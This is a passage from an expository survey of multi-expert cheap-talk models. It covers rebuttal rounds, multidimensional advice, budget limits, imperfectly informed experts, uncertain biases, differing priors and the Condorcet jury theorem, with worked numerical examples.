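|---|---|---|---|
| −1/12 | 1/12 | below 5/6 | 0.0004 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | above 0.6 | 0.0105 |
| −½ | 1/3 | below 1/3 | 0.0247 |
| −1/3 | ½ | none | 0.0833 |
| −½ | ½ | none | 0.0833 |

In each pair with unequal biases, the decision maker does better when the less biased expert speaks last. He can deter the first speaker's lies because he would himself consider some decisions too high or too low. An extremist always wants a decision further in his own direction, so he would dispute even a truthful report whenever doing so could get him one.

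The crossfire proof and the result about two hawks both assume that a higher state never leads to a lower decision. Krishna and Morgan say that their conclusions for opposed biases hold even without this assumption.

### Letting the first speaker reply

When the opposed experts are moderate, the self-serving test fails at only one end of the scale. If the hawk speaks last, the decision maker can't learn the highest states exactly, and if the dove speaks last, she can't learn the lowest. In the version of their paper published in 2001, Krishna and Morgan add a round of rebuttal, in which the first expert answers the second, and this can let her learn every state exactly.

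One way to arrange it, with biases of 1/12 and −1/12, is to let the dove open, the hawk answer and the dove reply. If the state is below ½, the dove names it, and the decision maker applies the self-serving test to the hawk's answer to decide whom to believe. If the state is above ½, the dove says only that it is above ½. The hawk then names it, and the decision maker applies the same test to the dove's reply. Each expert therefore has the last word for the states where he can still punish the other's lie.

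The dove might try to claim the last word when he shouldn't have it. Suppose the state is 0.3 and he says it is above ½. The hawk can then name 0.3, and the decision-maker accepts that unless the dove's reply passes the test. To pass, the dove would have to name 0.13 or less, which is at least as far from his ideal as 0.3 is. He could also lie in the other direction and name 0.45 when the state is 0.7, but then the hawk would answer with his own ideal, 0.78.

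The dove is a suitable last speaker in any state above 2c, where c is the size of his bias. Below that, he would rather have a decision of zero than the correct one. The hawk is a suitable last speaker in any state below 1 − 2b. The arrangement therefore works if every state has at least one suitable last speaker, which means that 2c is no more than 1 − 2b, or

|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ ½

as with simultaneous reports. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, both experts are extreme in every state between 0.4 and 0.6, even though neither is an extremist over the whole scale.

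More rounds of debate don't raise this limit as long as the experts don't randomise. Either expert can act throughout the debate as if the state were different, so the argument for the limit under simultaneous reports still applies.

Rebuttal doesn't give full revelation with two hawks. Suppose again that the state is 0.5 and the first hawk opens with 0.55. The second repeats it. The first could use his reply to correct the figure, but he lied because he wanted a higher decision. Neither hawk wants to expose the exaggeration, so another round doesn't reveal the state.

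### Longer conversations

A longer conversation can help even when there is only one expert. In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) let the decision-maker and the expert meet face to face before the expert writes a report. In almost all cases, there is then an equilibrium that both prefer, before the expert learns the state, to every equilibrium with a single report. This includes some cases in which the expert is so biased that the decision-maker would learn nothing from a single report.

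The meeting helps because the two of them can use it to create a risk that neither controls. They can each name a number at the same moment and let the sum determine what happens next, like a coin toss. Neither can shift the odds by choosing a different number.

Suppose the hawk has a bias of 1/12. In the meeting he says whether the state is below 0.1. If it is, she chooses 0.05. If it isn't, they hold the lottery. With a probability of about 0.89, she then learns from his written report whether the state is above or below 0.38, and chooses about 0.69 or 0.24. Otherwise she ignores the report and chooses 0.55. In a state below 0.1, the hawk would like a decision somewhat higher than 0.05, but he doesn't exaggerate because he might end up with 0.55, which is far too high for him. Her loss is about 0.026, compared with 0.028 without the meeting.

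This gain is small, far less than she gets from a hawk and a dove under the self-serving test. It also depends on both experts speaking at the same time, because one who heard the other's number first could choose the outcome of the lottery.

Experts can also use a long conversation to hide things from listeners. In *Subversive Conversations*, Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025) study two experts who want the same decision but know different facts, which they have to share in front of an observer who may object to their decision. Antic and colleagues describe this setting as the opposite of Krishna and Morgan's, where the experts have the same information but different preferences.

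In their example, two managers are considering a mine. One knows its economic benefit and the other its environmental cost, and each of these is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability. The managers want the mine if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. The public wants it only if the benefit is larger, and will accept it if there is at least an even chance of that.

If the first manager simply announced a benefit of zero, the managers would go ahead only when the cost was also zero. The public would then know that the mine was no better than break-even and would object. So the managers talk like this:

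- If the benefit is ½, the first manager says so. The second rejects the mine if the cost is 1 and otherwise approves it.
- If the benefit is 0 or 1, the first manager says only that it isn't ½. The second approves the mine if the cost is 0.
- If the cost is higher than that, the second manager says so. The first then approves the mine if the benefit is 1 and rejects it if the benefit is 0.

Whenever the managers approve the mine, the public knows from what it has heard that the mine is equally likely to be worthwhile or to just break even. So the public has no grounds to object, and the managers make the same choices they would have made in private. They have no reason to deviate from this strategy, since it always gets them what they want.

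They can't always manage this. The cases in which everyone favours approval must at the outset be at least as likely as those in which only the managers do, and sometimes even that isn't enough. Suppose each manager has a signal that is good with probability 2/3. The managers want to approve if at least one signal is good, while the observer wants both to be good. Both are good with probability 4/9, and exactly one is good with probability 4/9, so the observer would be willing to accept approval if he knew only that the managers wanted it. But if the first manager approves as soon as she sees a good signal, too few of the remaining cases have two good signals, and the observer will object to approval in them. Antic and colleagues show that no conversation, however long, can solve this problem.

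## Questions with several dimensions

So far the decision has been a single number, but most real decisions involve several. Suppose the head of government must decide how much to give the army and how much to give the navy. The state is now a pair of numbers, θ₁ for what the army needs and θ₂ for what the navy needs, and each expert's bias also has two parts. A general with a bias of (1, 0) wants the army to get 1 more than it needs and the navy to get exactly what it needs. Everyone's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the pair he or she likes best. For now, θ₁ and θ₂ can take any value.

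Battaglini found that two experts who know the state can usually reveal all of it in this setting, whatever the size of their biases.

### Asking each expert about the other's service

Suppose the second expert is an admiral with a bias of (0, 1). The general agrees with the decision-maker about the navy, and the admiral agrees with her about the army. So she asks the general what the navy needs and the admiral what the army needs, and does what they say.

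If the admiral tells the truth, the army gets θ₁ whatever the general says. The general would have liked θ₁ + 1, and this costs him 1, but he can't do anything about it. He can only change the navy's money. If he reports r, his loss is

1 + (r − θ₂)²

which is smallest when r = θ₂. The admiral is in the same position with the services swapped, so both tell the truth.

If a hawk with bias (1, 1) replaces the admiral, she can't simply trust him about either service, because he wants more for both. But he would divide any given total exactly as she would. She therefore asks the general for the total, θ₁ + θ₂, and the hawk for the army's needs, θ₁. The army gets the amount the hawk reports, and the navy gets the rest of the general's total.

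The hawk's report settles the army's budget, so if the general overstates the total, the extra money goes to the navy, where he doesn't want it. The general's report settles the total, so if the hawk overstates the army's needs by u, the army gets u too much and the navy u too little. His loss is

(u − 1)² + (u + 1)² = 2 + 2u²

and he does best with u = 0.

Asking each expert about something on which he is unbiased would not have been enough. Suppose she had asked the general for θ₂ and the hawk for the difference θ₁ − θ₂, the quantities on which they each agree with her. She would then add the hawk's difference to the general's figure to get the army's budget, so the general could get more for the army by overstating what the navy needs. An overstatement of ½ would cut his loss from 1 to ½. Whether an expert is honest depends on how his report can change the decision, which may differ from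 what the report is about.

### Why the size of the bias drops out

In general, each expert's report should settle the decision in the direction of the other expert's bias. Each expert reports b·θ = b₁θ₁ + b₂θ₂, where b = (b₁, b₂) is the other expert's bias. With biases of (1, 0) and (1, 1), this rule gives the two questions above.

An expert with bias b then has the loss

|y − θ − b|² = |y − θ|² − 2b·(y − θ) + |b|²

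His interests conflict with the decision-maker's only in the middle term, which the other expert's truthful report makes zero. The last term is a constant. The remaining term, |y − θ|², is the decision-maker's own loss, so he wants to minimise it too. The general would report the same number with a bias of (1000, 0) as with a bias of (1, 0), though he would be far unhappier with the outcome.

The two reports give her two equations in two unknowns. These have exactly one solution unless one bias is a multiple of the other, so the construction requires the biases to be linearly independent. Nearly parallel biases meet this requirement, but they make her answer very sensitive to errors in the reports. If the biases are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), she has to multiply the difference between the two reports by 100 to find the navy's needs, so an error of 0.01 in either report changes the navy's budget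 by 1.

The construction fails when the experts' biases are exact opposites. Suppose the second expert, alongside the general, is a critic of the army with a bias of (−1, 0). Both can be trusted about the navy, but neither can be trusted about the army. Under the rule, the decision maker asks each of them for θ₁ (with the sign reversed for the critic), which both want to distort. She can learn θ₂ from either one, but learning θ₁ is again the hawk-and-dove problem on a line. If the second expert's bias were (2, 0) instead, both would be hawks on the army, and she could believe the lower figure.

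So it helps her to have experts who disagree with her about different things. The construction fails in only a few cases, and one of them is the typical staged debate, where two experts are biased in opposite directions on the same issue.

### Mistakes, side deals and speaking order

Any two reports are consistent with some state, so this equilibrium needs no disagreement action and no strange beliefs to justify one. A small misreading by one expert causes a small error in the decision, provided the biases are not nearly parallel. The equilibrium also survives Battaglini's own test, in which each expert has a small chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. But the decision maker can no longer cross-check the reports, so if the admiral is badly wrong about the army, she cannot detect it from the general's report.

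The general and the admiral could both gain from a side deal in which each overstated the needs of the other's service by ½. Both services would get ½ too much, and each expert's loss would fall from 1 to ½. But the deal doesn't hold, because once the admiral has inflated the army's figure, the general still does best by reporting the navy's needs truthfully, and the admiral can foresee this. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium between the two once the decision-maker has settled on her rule. To sustain the deal, the experts would need a way to bind each other or a chance to return favours later.

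The construction is more likely to fail when the experts speak in turn. Suppose the general speaks before the hawk and overstates the total by 1. The hawk now has an extra 1 to divide and does best by giving half of it to each service. The general's loss falls from 1 to ½ and the hawk's from 2 to ½, so the general will lie. The construction still works in turn when the two biases are at right angles, as with the general and the admiral, because neither then wants to adjust his report in response to the other's lie.

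The experts need to know very little about each other. The general needs to know only that the decision-maker will learn the truth about the army from the admiral, not how biased the admiral is. The decision-maker needs to know the direction of each expert's bias, and the experts need to know that she knows it.

Battaglini used the result to defend the informational theory of congressional committees, to which Gilligan and Krehbiel's model belongs. Krehbiel had found that about a third of committees were significantly more liberal or conservative than the chamber. This is hard to explain with one dimension, because a chamber that wants information should prefer committees with views close to its own. With several dimensions, distance doesn't matter. In effect, the chamber chooses a direction for each committee to decide along, so that the committee will propose what the chamber wants. An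 observer who saw every proposal pass might wrongly conclude that the committee was in charge.

His opening example fits the construction less well. When the House debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups presented evidence about health and the environment, while opponents of tighter rules talked about unemployment in the car industry. If the environmentalists' bias was towards cleaner air, the House would, under the construction, believe them about jobs and the car makers about health. But each side talked about the subject on which it was most biased. Both sides were also choosing which data to disclose, which differs from cheap talk.

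### Budgets and other limits

In a real budget, no item can be negative and the total is limited. Ambrus and Takahashi show how these limits affect Battaglini's construction. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the facts warrant, a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military, and neither is biased about healthcare, which gets what is left. Under Battaglini's construction, the policymaker would take the military figure from the left-wing analyst and the education figure from the right-wing one.

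Suppose the right shares of the budget are 0.5 for education and 0.4 for the military. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 0.4 for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 0.7 for education, so their reports add up to 110% of the budget. This never happens when both tell the truth, so she again needs a disagreement action, and some choices would give an analyst a reason to lie. If she responded by giving each item a third, a right-wing analyst with a bias of 0.2 would claim that education needed 0.95 in a state where the military deserved only 0.1.

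In this case, she can simply cut both figures in proportion until they fit the budget. If the right-wing analyst lied, the military figure was the true one, so the cut takes the military below what it needs, which he likes even less than the result of telling the truth. The same goes for the left-wing analyst and education. Putting the whole budget into healthcare would also deter both of them. The example shows that Battaglini's construction is incomplete when the budget is limited, but she can still learn the truth.

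Whether she can do so in general depends on the shape of the set of feasible decisions. As an expert's bias grows, he cares more about moving the decision in the direction of his bias and less about anything else. To deter two such experts, she needs a single feasible decision that is as far as possible from what each of them wants. Ambrus and Takahashi call the two directions of bias similar, relative to the feasible set, if such a decision exists. They prove that, when the set is bounded, full revelation is possible for biases of every size in those directions if and only if the directions are similar. Otherwise, it is possible for small biases and impossible for large enough ones.

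The budget analysts have similar biases because the all-healthcare budget spends the least possible on both education and the military. The same theorem also applies when decisions lie on a single scale. Two hawks share a worst decision, the bottom of the scale, but a hawk and a dove have different worst decisions.

If the feasible set has a smooth edge, only biases in exactly the same direction are similar. Suppose the pair of army and navy budgets must stay within a distance of 1 from last year's pair. The general's bias is (1.5, 0), and the army needs a cut of 1 while the navy needs no change. This state lies on the edge of the feasible set, and the general prefers every other feasible decision to the correct one. For the decision maker to learn the state, the admiral's report must therefore determine the decision, whatever the general says. But then the admiral can make the same report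 when the navy needs slightly less than last year, so that the navy keeps its old budget. He will do this even if his bias is tiny, as long as the true state is close enough to the one in the example.

On this disc, Ambrus and Takahashi find that experts with biases in different directions can reveal everything exactly when neither bias is larger than the radius, even if the biases are directly opposed. With equal and opposed biases, each can be as large as 1 on a disc of diameter 2, but only ½ on a line of length 2. The disc allows larger biases because the decision maker can punish a disagreement about the army with a bad decision about the navy.

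But she would need implausible beliefs to do so. Unless the biases point in exactly the same direction, no fully revealing equilibrium on a two-dimensional set with a smooth edge passes the diagonal continuity test, however small the biases are. This weakens Battaglini's claim that an extra dimension removes the need for implausible beliefs, because his construction avoids them only when there are no limits on the state.

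Partial information is more robust. Under mild conditions, if the biases are not exactly opposed, there is an equilibrium that passes the test and conveys at least some fixed amount of information, no matter how large the biases become. In one dimension, two experts with extreme, opposed biases convey nothing, so adding a second dimension makes a difference here.

### When she doesn't know the direction of a bias

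Battaglini's construction makes the size of a bias irrelevant only if the decision-maker knows its direction exactly. Suppose she believes that the general cares only about the army, but his bias is (10, 1), less than six degrees from the direction she assumes. If she asks him about the navy, he will overstate its needs by 1. If his bias were (100, 10), its direction would be the same, but he would overstate the navy's needs by 10.

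Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study a decision-maker whose decisions are limited. She knows the range of directions in which each expert's bias may point, but not its exact direction or its size, which can be arbitrarily large. They find that full revelation is possible if and only if it would be possible for every pair of directions in those ranges if she knew them. This condition is demanding because her response to a disagreement must deter both experts from lying, whatever their biases are. But when it holds, she can always deter them with small punishments for small disagreements, so there is also an equilibrium that tolerates small mistakes.

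They also give a "min rule" that works whenever any rule does. In the budget example, each analyst names a full budget. She takes the lower of the two education figures and the lower of the two military figures, and gives the rest to healthcare. A lie can then only reduce what the two items get. This extends the rule of believing the lower of two hawks' figures. It works even if each analyst wants more for both items in proportions she doesn't know.

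The rule works only if both analysts are hawks of this kind. If the left-wing analyst might also want to take a little money from the military, then when his bias is large, his least favourite budget spends everything on the military, which would delight the right-wing analyst. The two no longer share a worst decision, and by the theorem of Meyer and colleagues, the mere possibility of this rules out full revelation.

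### One expert and several issues

She can use half of Battaglini's construction with only one expert if the needs of the two services are unrelated. She consults the general alone, asks him about the navy, and ignores everything he says about the army. But Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, point out that news about one dimension often carries news about another, and show that this limits what an expert can convey.

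Suppose both needs lie between 0 and 1 and have a weak positive correlation, so that when she raises her estimate of the navy's needs by 0.1, she also raises her estimate of the army's by 0.01. The general's bias is (10, 0). If she believed what he said about the navy, an overstatement of x would get the army an extra 0.1x. This would raise his payoff by about 2x, while the error in the navy's budget would lower it by only x². He would gain from any overstatement that the scale allows, so she can't believe him.

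Levy and Razin's longer working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that a single expert with a large enough bias can convey nothing except in knife-edge cases. Two equally informed experts avoid this problem because the admiral has already told the decision maker exactly what the army needs, so nothing the general says about the navy gives her a reason to change her mind about the army. If the admiral had only a rough idea of the army's needs, the general's answer would again affect both budgets. Levy and Razin conjecture that their negative result extends to several imperfectly informed experts.

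A single biased expert can sometimes give useful information by comparing two needs. Suppose the needs of the two services are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she consults only a hawk with an equal bias on both. If that bias were ¼ or more, he would say nothing useful about either service alone. But he can say which service needs more, and she then gives 2/3 to that service and 1/3 to the other. A false answer wouldn't raise the total and would only give more money to the service that needs less, so he tells the truth however large his bias is. Her expected loss falls from 1/6 to 1/9. He could even tell her the exact difference between the two needs.

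Chakraborty and Harbaugh, whose work Levy and Razin discuss, studied when such comparisons are credible. Their strongest result concerns an expert whose preferences over decisions don't depend on the facts, such as a salesman who wants as high a valuation as possible for each of his products. If she knows his preferences, there is always some comparison he can make credibly, even if he cares much more about one product than another. Suppose he says which side of a line through the middle of the set of states the true state is on. Each answer leads to a decision, and he will usually prefer one of the two. If the line is turned gradually through half a circle, the two sides swap places and his preference reverses, so at some angle in between he must be indifferent and have no reason to lie.

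This is consistent with Levy and Razin, even though a very biased expert also cares little about the facts, because the salesman is exactly indifferent between the two answers in every state. An expert who cares even slightly about the facts prefers one answer in almost every state. He can then convey information only if the states in which he would switch answers also match the line that produced the two decisions, and generally they don't. They match for the hawk because he puts equal weight on both services. Levy and Razin show that if he cared slightly more about errors on one service, a large enough bias would leave him unable to convey anything.

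With smaller biases, comparisons don't depend on such a coincidence. Levy and Razin consider an expert with a bias of 0.4 on one issue and 0.3 on the other, each too large for him to say anything useful about that issue alone. In our example, he is a hawk whose bias is larger for the army than for the navy. He can still tell her whether the navy's needs exceed the army's by more than about 0.255. If he says they do, she gives the army 0.25 and the navy 0.75. Otherwise she gives the army 0.60 and the navy 0.40. Her expected loss is about 0.118, compared with 0.167 if she hears nothing.

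## Imperfect knowledge, hidden biases and honest disagreement

So far the experts have known the state exactly, so conflicting reports have always meant that somebody lied. Experts who can misread the evidence will sometimes disagree even when both are honest, and a decision-maker who punishes every mismatch will punish honest experts too. She also can't choose the punishment freely, because if mismatches occur even under honest reporting, Bayes' theorem determines what she should believe after one, and she has to act on that belief.

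### Two experts with one clue each

*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) studies a legislature advised by two partly informed committees. *On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022) adapts that model. The state is again uniform between 0 and 1, and each expert gets a single clue, which reads "high" with a probability equal to the state (70% in state 0.7) and "low" otherwise. Averaged over all states, two independent clues conflict one time in three.

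If the decision-maker trusts both experts, she chooses ¼ after two low reports, ½ after one low and one high, and ¾ after two high reports. A false report moves her decision by ¼, whatever the other expert says. A hawk with a low clue gains from lying only if his bias is more than half that distance, so both experts are honest when neither bias is larger than 1/8.

In this case, the decision maker can't use one report to catch a lie in the other, so two experts with opposed biases are no better or worse for her than two biased in the same direction.

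If the decision maker consults only one expert, she chooses 1/3 or 2/3, depending on his report. A false report then moves the decision by 1/3, so he is honest if his bias is at most 1/6. An expert with a bias of 0.15 would tell the truth if consulted alone but lie if consulted with an honest colleague, because the colleague's report makes his own count for less and a lie no longer risks moving the decision further than he wants.

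Battaggion and Karakoç also let the clues overlap. With probability k, the two experts hold the same clue, though neither knows it. The largest bias that allows honesty is then

1/(4(2 + k))

which falls towards 1/12 as k approaches 1. But if k is exactly 1, honest reports never conflict, and cross-checking works again. If the hawk says "high" and the dove says "low", she can choose 0, and she can answer the opposite conflict with ½. A hawk and a dove are then both honest with biases of up to 1/3 each. Even a tiny chance of an honest conflict rules this out, because she would then have to answer a conflict with ½.

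### Asking each expert for one digit

Battaglini showed that a hawk and a dove whose biases exceed some threshold cannot fully reveal the truth on a single scale if there is a small chance that they misread it. This holds however long the scale is. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, found that the decision-maker can still get as close to full revelation as she likes if the scale is long enough relative to the biases and misreadings are rare enough.

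Suppose she divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten blocks, and each block into ten cells of width 0.01. She labels each cell with two numbers from 1 to 10. The first expert reports the first number and the second expert reports the second. In each block, the first numbers run from 1 to 10. The second numbers run in the same order but start one higher in each new block, and go back to 1 after 10.

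A state of 0.534 lies in the fourth cell of the sixth block, whose label is (4, 9). If both experts are honest, she chooses the middle of that cell, 0.535. If the first expert names another number while the second says 9, the nearest decisions he can get are 0.445 and 0.625. If he is a hawk with a bias of 0.04, he wants 0.574, which is closer to 0.535 than to either of those. The nearest decisions the second expert can get by lying are 0.435 and 0.635. With biases of up to 0.04 in any direction, neither expert gains by lying in any state.

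Either number alone leaves ten narrow cells, spread across the scale, where the state could be, but together they give the state to within 0.005. Every pair of numbers belongs to some cell, so no pair proves that anyone lied, and she needs no disagreement action. When an expert completely misreads the state, her decision will be badly wrong. But if such errors are rare, her best response to each pair hardly changes, and both experts still strictly prefer to be honest.

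The scheme breaks down if the experts' readings are always slightly off. Suppose the state is 0.54, on the border between two cells, and the experts read 0.539 and 0.541. They report 4 and 10, which together label a cell around 0.635. An expert whose reading is close to a border will start to second-guess it. The other expert will adjust to that, and the adjustments can spread until honest reporting collapses everywhere. Ambrus and Lu don't know how much a single round of reports can convey in general with errors of this kind, but they give two other procedures that work.

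| Experts' errors | Procedure | Range of states | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, but of any size | One report each, at the same time | Long relative to the biases, or unlimited if extreme states are unlikely enough | The state, to within any margin she chooses, almost always |
| Constant, but within a fixed limit | Private reports to a neutral mediator | Unlimited | Both experts' readings |
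| Constant and within a fixed limit, under stricter conditions | Two rounds of open reports | Unlimited, or long relative to the biases | The first expert's reading |

If the two experts' reports are close enough that both could be honest, the mediator passes them on to the decision maker. Otherwise he invents a pair of reports around a random number, which he draws from a distribution so spread out that the experts' expected loss is infinite. The decision maker can't tell the invented pair from a real one, so she acts on it. Any lie carries some risk of this outcome, and that risk is enough to deter lying. The proof is neat, but it relies on unlimited losses, and the error in a real budget is always finite.

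With two rounds, the first expert announces where the borders between cells should lie. He picks them so that the second expert's reading is certain to fall in the same cell as his own. Each expert then reports his number. Many different readings lead to the same borders, so the announcement alone doesn't reveal the state.

Honesty would be easier to get if she could commit to a response in advance. If she promised to toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1 whenever the reports conflicted, a hawk and a dove would be honest with any biases below ½, and they would stay honest if misreadings were rare enough.

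### Errors in several dimensions

Small errors do little damage to Battaglini's construction for the general and the admiral. In it, the decision-maker learns the army's needs from the admiral alone. When both experts make errors, she would like to average their readings, but the general inflates his as soon as she gives it any weight.

*Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (Battaglini, 2004) analyses this trade-off between honest reports and the number of readings the decision-maker can combine. The trade-off makes full revelation impossible, but her loss from it approaches zero as the experts' readings become more precise, or as she consults more experts with similar biases. Ambrus and Lu caution that Battaglini's multidimensional model is special because it assumes that the state can be any point in the space and that she considers every point equally likely beforehand.

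Better-informed experts aren't always more useful, however. *Advice and Competence* (2025) argues that more competent advisers give less informative advice in many important circumstances. The standard example shows how this can happen with one expert. If a hawk with a bias of 0.2 knows the state exactly, he can credibly say only whether it is above 0.1, and the decision maker's loss is 0.061. If he knew only whether the state was above ½, he would be honest, because a lie would move the decision from ¼ to ¾, which is further than he wants. The decision maker's loss would then be 0.021.

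### When the decision-maker doesn't know the bias

If the decision-maker doesn't know what an expert wants, she learns something from his report about both him and the state. Suppose she consults one expert who has one clue. He is equally likely to be a mild expert, who reports his clue honestly, or a strong hawk, who always says "high". If he says "low", she knows that he is mild and that the clue was low, so she chooses 1/3. If he says "high", there is a one-in-three chance that he is a strong hawk whose clue was low. She therefore chooses 5/9, whereas she would choose 2/3 if she knew he was mild.

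*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies financial analysts whose incentives investors are unsure of. An investor who suspects that an analyst wants a higher share price can take "sell" at face value but has to discount "buy".

This discount also makes mild experts less honest. A false "high" now moves the decision by only 2/9, so a mild hawk tells the truth only if his bias is at most 1/9. If she knew he was mild, the limit would be 1/6.

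A second opinion can make this worse. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, shows that a decision-maker who is worried enough about extremely biased experts may do better with one expert than with two. In our example, adding a second expert of the same uncertain kind lowers the limit on a mild hawk's bias from 0.111 to about 0.105. If his bias is below both limits, the second opinion reduces the decision-maker's loss from 0.074 to 0.066. If it is 0.108, he would be honest as the only expert but not alongside another. This harm arises only when she uses both reports, since there is always an equilibrium in which she ignores one expert.

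Battaggion and Karakoç find that a decision maker can prefer experts whose clues overlap when the experts are likely enough to be strongly biased. If both experts hold the same clue, she learns everything either of them knows from one honest report of "low". But the gain can be very small. If only one expert in five is mildly biased, and mildly biased experts are honest, her loss is 0.07729 with independent clues and 0.07724 with a shared one.

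### Asking experts to declare their bias

Li and Madarász showed in 2008 that finding out an expert's bias before listening to him can backfire. Suppose one expert knows the state exactly, and his bias is 1/5 with probability 3/5 and otherwise 1/6. If the decision maker knows his bias, he can tell her whether the state is above 0.1 when it is 1/5, or above 0.167 when it is 1/6, and her expected loss is 0.0559. If she doesn't know his bias, the two boundaries move closer together, to about 0.114 and 0.148. She then learns more from him when his bias is 1/5 and less when it is 1/6, and her expected loss falls slightly, to 0.0556.

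In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) ask whether experts would declare their biases honestly. In their model, an expert declares his bias before he learns the state. If the decision-maker consults only one expert, that expert does not declare his bias honestly in any equilibrium in which his later advice is useful. With the biases above, the more biased expert can cut his expected loss from 0.101 to 0.088 by claiming the smaller bias, because the decision-maker then corrects less for his exaggeration.

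She could try to reward him for admitting the larger bias by moving to an equilibrium with more intervals. But the less biased expert would then want to claim the larger bias too. Suppose she uses n intervals after one declaration and m after the other. For both types to be honest, the biases b and b′ would have to satisfy

(b − b′)²(2 − 1/n − 1/m) ≤ 0

which is impossible unless n and m are both 1, so that she ignores the advice either way.

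Two experts who compete for the job can declare their biases honestly. In one example with the same two biases, the decision maker picks an expert at random if both declare the same bias, and then listens to his advice. If the declarations differ, she hires the one who declares the smaller bias but ignores his advice. An expert with the larger bias who claims the smaller one therefore risks winning the job and having no influence. Both types are honest if between 61% and 81% of experts have the larger bias, and if missing out on the job is bad enough for them. At 70%, however, her loss is 0.069, more than the 0.057 she would lose by hiring an expert at random without asking about bias.

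In another example, the biases are 0.072 and 0.2, and a public lottery helps decide whom she hires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that declarations leave her better off, but this doesn't seem to hold. They assume that experts who never declare a bias could convey at most two intervals. By their formula, this requires at least 11.8% of experts to have the larger bias, but in their example only between 6.8% and 9.2% do. At 8%, there is an equilibrium with three intervals and no declarations, and her loss in it is about 0.0261, compared with 0.0269 with declarations. So competition can make experts honest about their biases, but these examples don't show that she gains from it.

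### Lying to look unbiased

An unbiased expert may still lie if he worries about seeming biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, though she suspects he might not.

Suppose again that half of all experts are strong hawks who always say "high", and that the others are unbiased. If an expert says "low", the decision maker is certain that he is unbiased. If he says "high", she puts the chance that he is unbiased at one in three. An unbiased expert with a high clue therefore damages his reputation by reporting it. Saying "low" would move the decision from 5/9 to 1/3 and raise his expected loss by about 0.099. He will lie if a reputation for being unbiased is worth more to him than that increase.

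Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about his reputation, he conveys no information at all. This can happen even in a repeated version of the model, where he cares about his reputation only because he wants the decision maker to listen to his advice later. Strong hawks also want her to listen later, so they have a reason to tell the truth more often now.

### The same aims but different beliefs

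Advisers can also disagree with the decision-maker because their initial beliefs differ from hers. Suppose the state can be any number. Before seeing any evidence, she expects it to be 0 and her adviser expects it to be 1, each with a variance of 1. If both knew the state, they would want the same decision. The adviser then sees a reading x, which equals the state plus an error that also has a variance of 1.

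If she believed his report of x, she would weight the reading and her prior expectation equally and choose x/2. He weights the reading and his own expectation equally, so he thinks the best decision is (x + 1)/2. He therefore always wants a decision ½ higher than the one she would make, and is as tempted to exaggerate as a hawk with a bias of ½, though he might sincerely think he was helping her.

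The gap shrinks as the evidence improves. If the error had a variance of 1/9, they would both rely mostly on the reading, and he would want a decision only 0.1 higher than hers. If he knew the state exactly, their prior beliefs wouldn't matter and he would have no reason to lie. A real hawk would want a higher decision however good the evidence was.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows that a difference of opinion can also make an adviser work harder to find evidence. In this example, he expects to lose 2 if she decides without evidence and 0.75 if she sees the reading, so he gains 1.25 by getting it. An adviser who shared her prior would gain only 0.5, whether he was unbiased or a hawk with a bias of 1. The adviser who disagrees with her gains more because he expects the evidence to persuade her of his view. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive.

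In one model, an adviser can withhold evidence, and he withholds more the further his opinion is from the decision maker's. If he brings her nothing, she may suspect that he found something that didn't suit him. Her suspicion gives him another reason to look for evidence, called the motive to avoid prejudice. When she can choose from a wide range of advisers, she does best to pick one who disagrees with her at least a little.

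### What a disagreement reveals

When two experts disagree, the decision maker can learn something from the size of the gap between their reports. If honest readings are never more than 0.05 from the state, two honest reports can't be more than 0.1 apart. If the gap is larger, she knows that at least one expert has lied, but not which one. If it is smaller, either or both may still have lied.

She can learn more if she knows which way an expert might be biased. Suppose two experts each have an independent clue, and each is equally likely to be mild and honest or a strong hawk. If one says "low" and the other "high", her best decision is 0.375, below the midpoint of ½. The expert who said "low" must be honest, but the one who said "high" may be a hawk who also had a low clue.

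The judge's own knowledge helps too, even if it is rough. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who hears from an expert who knows the state and a quack who knows nothing. Both want only to be chosen. Their leading application is a person who compares answers from two AI chatbots. The state lies between −1 and 1, and the judge's own reading of it is off by at most a known margin. In the best equilibrium for her, the expert tells the truth and the quack guesses at random. If the margin is 0.1, the quack's guess fits her reading a little under one time in ten. The rest of the time, she can identify the expert and learn the state.

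When both claims fit her reading, she can't tell who is the expert, and she favours the more extreme claim. Moderate claims are more likely to fit whatever she has seen, so if she chose at random, the quack would do better by keeping his guesses near the middle.

The decision maker can't tell from a single recommendation whether an adviser has a different prior or different aims. In the example with a reading x, an adviser who expected the state to be 1 would want (x + 1)/2 whatever the reading, and so would a hawk with a bias of ½ who shared her prior. She could tell them apart only by getting them better evidence, which would shrink the first adviser's disagreement with her but not the hawk's.

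## Large groups of experts

When many people each hold a weak clue to the same fact, their errors tend to cancel out. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about this for a jury choosing between two verdicts. Each juror has an independent clue that points to the right verdict with a probability above ½. If every juror votes according to his clue, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each clue is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

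The theorem assumes that jurors vote honestly, so a decision-maker who consults a large panel of biased experts can rely on the theorem only if the experts still report what they know.

### Voting as if one vote decides

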